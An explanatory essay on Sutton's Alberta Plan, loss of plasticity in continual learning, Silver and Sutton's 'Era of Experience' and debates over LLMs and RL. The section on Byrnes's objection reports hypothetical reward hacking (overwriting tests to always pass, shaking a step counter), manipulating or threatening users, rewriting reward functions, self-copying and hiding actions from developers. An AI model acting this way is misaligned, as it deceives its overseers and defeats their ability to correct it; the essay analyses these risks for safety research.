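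The hypothesis gives a good reason for agents to adapt, but it doesn't specify how. An agent could keep its network fixed and adapt by taking notes or using its recent observations. The Alberta Plan, however, requires the learned parts themselves to keep changing, and standard neural networks are bad at this.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested this directly in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They took photographs sorted into 1,000 classes and made a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

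The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The preprint, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a drop from 89% to 77%. The networks could no longer learn new things well, which is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

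RL agents had the same problem. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every time. Most of the network's units had become dormant.

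Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score for each unit:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

The unit's output is h, and Σ|w| is the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if its output is near zero or its outgoing weights are small. With η = 0.99, the score changes slowly. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already computes. It then protects the new unit for a while, because the unit's score starts at zero and it would otherwise be replaced again immediately. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

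This is a simple version of the Alberta Plan's second step that uses random features instead of promising ones. It kept the photograph networks learning for thousands of tasks. It also kept the ant walking, but only when combined with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. L2 regularisation alone also worked fairly well in several tests.

Later tests have been less favourable. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal. They then disabled a leg, moved the goals or made the floor slippery, and let the robot go on learning for 1.5 million steps. In streaming learning, the robot updates its network after every step and then discards the experience, much as the Alberta Plan recommends. All the streaming methods below also limit the size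 of each update. The table gives the average success rate after the change:

| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 75% | 18% | 10% |
| Streaming, continual backpropagation | 70% | 25% | 15% |
| Streaming, layer normalisation | 54% | 44% | 28% |
| PPO, learning in batches | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Without further learning, the robot succeeded at most 6% of the time, so this is good evidence for streaming. Continual backpropagation helped a little in two cases and hurt in one. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, helped more in the same two cases. Results were weaker on harder tasks. With the best method, a robot arm learning to push a cube to a new position reached a peak success rate of 78%, then declined to around 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints never got far above the 8% it managed without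 learning.

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that adding continual backpropagation to an existing method generally did not improve results in simulated robot tasks. The paper suggests that the bottleneck there was stability, not plasticity. *A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) found that continual backpropagation kept a network able to learn, but that the network forgot tasks it had learned more than about ten tasks earlier, which is a serious weakness for a long-lived agent.

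A bigger network helps, up to a point. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) at each turn. From time to time they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Every model eventually got slower. The turn T at which this began grew with the number of parameters P:

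T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts trouble after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was fairly small, and that prediction is for a model much larger than any tested. But three of the smaller models also slowed down when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

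### The four changes in "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

The Alberta Plan aims to build an agent from its components up. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton start instead from existing AI systems and propose four changes. They argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement, and that agents should increasingly learn from data they generate by acting.

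The first change is that agents should learn from a continuous stream of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little over to the next conversation. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could instead follow their sleep and activity for months, and give advice whose benefits appear only later. The second change concerns what agents do and observe. They should act directly on the world, by running code, operating a telescope or controlling a laboratory robot, as well as by talking to people.

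The third change is to grounded rewards, which measure the results of an agent's actions. In much of language model training, a person judges an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. An expert might reject a cake recipe that would have turned out well, and an agent trained on that expert's judgement would never discover the recipe. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating the cake and saying whether it was tasty.

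The fourth change is in how agents think. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find better ones through experience. They worry that an agent that imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. A world model would let the agent check its ideas against results. For instance, it could predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and later correct the prediction.

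### A reward that users can adjust

An agent that pursued one fixed signal would be of little use to people with many different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function with two levels. If a user says "improve my fitness", a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a single number, which the agent learns to maximise. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to tune the reward function.

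Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a weighted sum shows the idea. Suppose each signal has a score from 0 to 1, and the reward starts as

0.2 × heart + 0.2 × sleep + 0.6 × steps

Under Plan A, the user runs before dawn, and the plan scores 0.6 for heart, 0.4 for sleep and 0.9 for steps. Plan B allows more rest and scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The agent chooses A because its total reward is 0.74, compared with 0.64 for B. After two weeks the exhausted user complains, and the system changes the weights to 0.2 for heart, 0.5 for sleep and 0.3 for steps. The agent then switches to B, which now totals 0.70 to A's 0.59. The agent has learned from measurements taken all day and only a few complaints from the user.

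Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in a reward that can change in response to people. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Another benefit they see is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt to broken hardware or a pandemic, and can notice when it is upsetting people. They also point out that physical experiments, such as drug trials, take time, which may slow down AI self-improvement. This would do little to slow progress in fields like programming, where an agent can test its work in seconds.

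"The Era of Experience" also lists risks. Agents may displace workers. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. The last two come directly from the changes the paper recommends, and they make the two-level scheme harder to operate, since users can only complain about what they notice.

### Byrnes's objection

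In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of RL agents of roughly this kind. But Byrnes, who works on making such agents safe, argues that the two-level scheme would fail.

Part of the objection is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the course. A program that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Both rewards are grounded, since they measure what happened, but they don't measure what the designers wanted.

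Byrnes suggests that the fitness assistant could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If it did this in the example above and otherwise followed plan B, the score for steps would rise to 1 and the total would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. The shaker raises the total whenever steps have any weight. Setting that weight to zero would remove the incentive to use the shaker, but also any reward for getting the user to walk. Byrnes makes the same point about a scheme with a hundred adjustable weights, arguing that if every setting is dangerous, a clever method of choosing between them doesn't help. Making the user's satisfaction the overall reward doesn't help either, because an agent could then increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the user.

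Byrnes also describes goal misgeneralisation. An agent judges its plans by a value function it learned from past rewards, and that function may be wrong about new situations. People's values can also differ from their rewards, as when they avoid an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would favour. Some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which changes their own rewards. That is sensible for a person, but a designer would not want an agent to rewrite its reward function. If an agent plans to do that, or to copy itself to another computer, correcting it afterwards is too late.

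Developers already deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, until an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. It might then hide what it is doing until the developers can't stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

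Silver was more cautious on a DeepMind podcast, which Byrnes quotes, than in the paper. He said that an agent that understood human distress would adapt as soon as it began to cause any, but also that "we're not there yet" and that an enormous amount of research remained. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to get very capable agents. Byrnes replied that training could probably correct flagrant lying and cheating in the language models of 2025, but that RL will have a much larger role in future agents. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that the reward functions of such agents are written in code, not in natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward function is a neural network, which could perhaps learn some of what a user means. Byrnes answers that agents would still game a learned reward, but in a different way.

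Byrnes argues convincingly that the scheme, as described, is not a solution. It can correct a badly chosen reward when people can see the problem and the agent can't interfere with their feedback, but those are the easier cases. His further claim that such an agent would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die is less certain, because it depends on how thoroughly real agents pursue their rewards and on whether someone finds a reward that makes them care about people. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, because something in the human brain makes people care about others, but he says nobody yet knows how it works.

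### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money than most research programmes of this kind. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn describes as Europe's largest seed investment. Three of the six cofounders who have since joined worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, runs RL at the company. AlphaStar learned in a simulated world with a clear reward, and Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that agents of that generation never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world. Ineffable's agents will have to do so if they are to learn from experience in the sense Silver and Sutton meant.

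Sutton's Oak Lab, which shares its name with the Alberta Plan's architecture, aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In 2025, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with "appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a strong enough foundation. But Constantin reports that when Sutton announced the company in July 2026, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas". The results on loss of plasticity give some support to his later view.

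## Are large language models the wrong place to start?

After pretraining an LLM on human text, developers usually train it further, often with RL. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that pretraining is a poor foundation for an agent that learns from experience, while Patel defended LLMs as a base for later RL. According to the episode's title, Sutton thinks LLMs are "a dead end", and Fortune (2025) soon quoted another podcaster who attributed the phrase to him. In the conversation, he made the milder claim that doing without a goal is "starting in the wrong place".

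### Goals and prior knowledge

Sutton considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and he thinks a goal must be about the world. Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

Patel's main argument was that pretraining gives a model a prior, a stock of reasonable ways to approach problems. The model then gets some answers right, which RL can strengthen. Sutton rejected this too. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, so there must be a way to show whether it is right. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton said an LLM in conversation has no such standard, so "there's no right thing to say".

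This argument works against pretraining alone, but an RL stage provides the standard that pretraining lacks. Patel pointed to LLMs that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that they surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such a system has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. But he distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions because it cannot calculate them from known rules.

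The prior matters because RL needs some successes to strengthen. If a pretrained model solves a problem one time in five, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If an untrained network would succeed one time in a billion, it will almost certainly fail all 16. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project in which agents tried to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking, but found rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs, which suggests that an LLM is at least a useful place to start.

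### Learning from surprise

Sutton also doubts that LLMs have a world model, because he thinks they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that anyone can ask an LLM how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model will reply but won't change if the user then responds differently than it predicted.

LLMs can adapt within a conversation, though. Patel gave the example of a model that drops a failing approach to a maths problem and tries another. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, added that models can keep notes in files and read them later. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

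Sutton had taken a more generous view earlier that year in "The Era of Experience", his paper with Silver. A footnote there allows an RL agent to adapt "by any means", including within the context window. By that standard, an LLM that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug is already learning from experience. The interview is consistent with the paper only if this is real learning but not enough.

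Sutton's later remarks suggest the same. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the founders of Oak Lab, his main complaint about LLM assistants is that "their weights never change". Javed accepts that context helps, but thinks an agent must also be able to revise what it learned long ago. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet.

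Patel came to share part of this concern. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he notes that a model rewarded only for a correct final result learns about one bit, right or wrong, from an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Animals also learn from everything they observe on the way. Patel suggests that a model could learn to fine-tune itself when it needs to, though he has heard that training on everything it sees works badly. Javed explains that an update based on a single example can cause catastrophic forgetting. The coding tool Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before it updates its autocomplete model. Javed counts that as continual learning, but it is a poor way for one user to teach one copy of the model something specific.

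The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz allowed that an architecture with continual learning might be better, but accused Sutton of a kind of essentialism, in which LLMs are said to be incapable of something because they lack a favoured property, regardless of what they actually do. This is a fair criticism of the claim about goals, but it has less force against the claim about weights, which is a fact about how most LLMs run.

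### Do people learn by imitation?

Patel defended learning from human text by arguing that children learn by copying the people around them. Sutton denied that children learn this way. He said babies wave their hands and move their eyes without an example to copy, and nobody can show them which muscles to use. In 2026 he gave the example of a pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris but still has to discover how to say "Paris". Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out.

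Sutton means supervised learning in the strict sense, as in behavioural cloning. Karpathy agrees that animals hardly ever learn this way. They may watch a demonstration, but nobody controls their limbs for them. But Sutton goes further than "Reward Is Enough", saying that psychologists recognise no basic animal learning process called imitation.

Some research on babies supports Sutton. Susan Jones concluded in a 2009 review, *The development of imitation in infancy*, that infants do not imitate others until their second year, though other psychologists have reported that newborns copy gestures such as sticking out the tongue. But Patel was also talking about older learners, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Each generation has to copy its elders and make small improvements. Sutton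 agreed, but called this copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Karpathy doubts that a squirrel starts from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, so it must inherit much of that ability from evolution. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Patel objected that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning more than it provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, and that the knowledge may even hold models back. He would like to strip most of it away and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.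 This is quite close to Sutton's worry about human data, but Karpathy would still start with an LLM to get to that core.

Even if Sutton is right about how animals learn, a machine doesn't have to learn the same way. Patel and Karpathy both compare this to planes, which don't fly the way birds do.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's other argument is historical. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay that many LLM researchers revere, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method overtakes the program by using far more computing power for search or learning. Chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost out to the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition,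 statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

LLMs improve with more computing power, so their developers tend to see them as confirming the bitter lesson. Sutton told Patel that they also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. But he said that in practice this has always turned out badly, perhaps because people become attached to the human-knowledge approach.

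The precedents are weaker than Sutton suggests. The chess and speech researchers wrote their knowledge in by hand, whereas LLMs extract it from text with a general learning method, which is why they have scaled so far. Go is a closer parallel, because AlphaGo learned first from human games and AlphaZero did better without them. But Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman and that AlphaZero used much more computing power. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. In 2025, Patel expected that LLMs would reach human-level AI first, and that the systems they then built would follow Sutton's design.

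By 2026 Sutton was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously but the finite amount of data on the internet will eventually limit them. Many laboratories hope to escape this limit with synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, where someone would have to understand the task before they could generate the right data. When the interviewers cited self-driving cars that train mainly in simulation, he replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator, and he would have the agent learn its own simulator instead.

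### Two systems that learned from reward

Silver and Sutton's own evidence for the new era includes two systems that start from pretrained models. One of them, AlphaProof, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

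The other system comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained LLM, and applied RL directly, without first training it on worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards correct answers and the required format, and the algorithm then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

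A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all 16 answers have the right format. If four are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing about which answer was better. The method therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

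Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try alternatives, although none of this was rewarded directly. This resembles the prediction in "Reward Is Enough" that abilities will emerge without rewards of their own. But the model had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who check their work. R1-Zero's answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek brought human-style examples back into the training of the final R1 model.

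These results are strong evidence that pretraining can provide a useful prior. They don't show that it provides the best one, since there was no comparable model that learned without human text.

### Does RL add new abilities?

Human data could still set a ceiling if RL only brings out what the pretrained model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

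Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but reduces the rate on B to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. This is awkward for Sutton's position, because distillation is a form of imitation.

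Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change this result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to each side. It examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

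*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by improving the simple steps that make up a complex solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 90% raises the success rate to about 12%. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach before, even if one can also call this sharpening an old ability.

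Studies of the networks' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that RL appeared to build from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that RL mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. That seems the most reasonable reading, and it implies that the base model strongly influences what RL can achieve but doesn't set a fixed limit.

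### What the results of 2026 add

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a polynomial called the permanent. The proof checker Lean can verify versions of both proofs. Nobody had written such a proof before, so AI can now go well beyond the results in its human data. However, the proofs do not show how much pretraining and RL each contributed. They also do not test Sutton's claim about the physical world, because he had already treated mathematics as a special case with known rules.

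The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work less tidy than mathematics. It gives them real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This makes it hard to argue that LLMs can pursue goals only in mathematics. But the projects are separate, so an agent could succeed at all of them without learning anything from one to the next.

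Patel changed his mind about the pace of progress that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have guessed superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Fast progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so Sutton could object that Patel is extrapolating from the exception.

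Sutton has also softened his tone. He told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, and estimated that fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He didn't say how he arrived at this figure, so it can't be checked against a benchmark. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed went further, saying that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

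That is close to what Patel argued in 2025. The remaining disagreement is whether today's LLMs can become such learners. Javed thinks they can't simply switch to Oak Lab's algorithms, because those algorithms also learn how to learn, including how quickly each weight should change, and must do so from the start of training. He would train a new foundation model with them instead. Neither the proofs nor the freelance projects test this claim, because a model can succeed at both without changing its weights over months of use.
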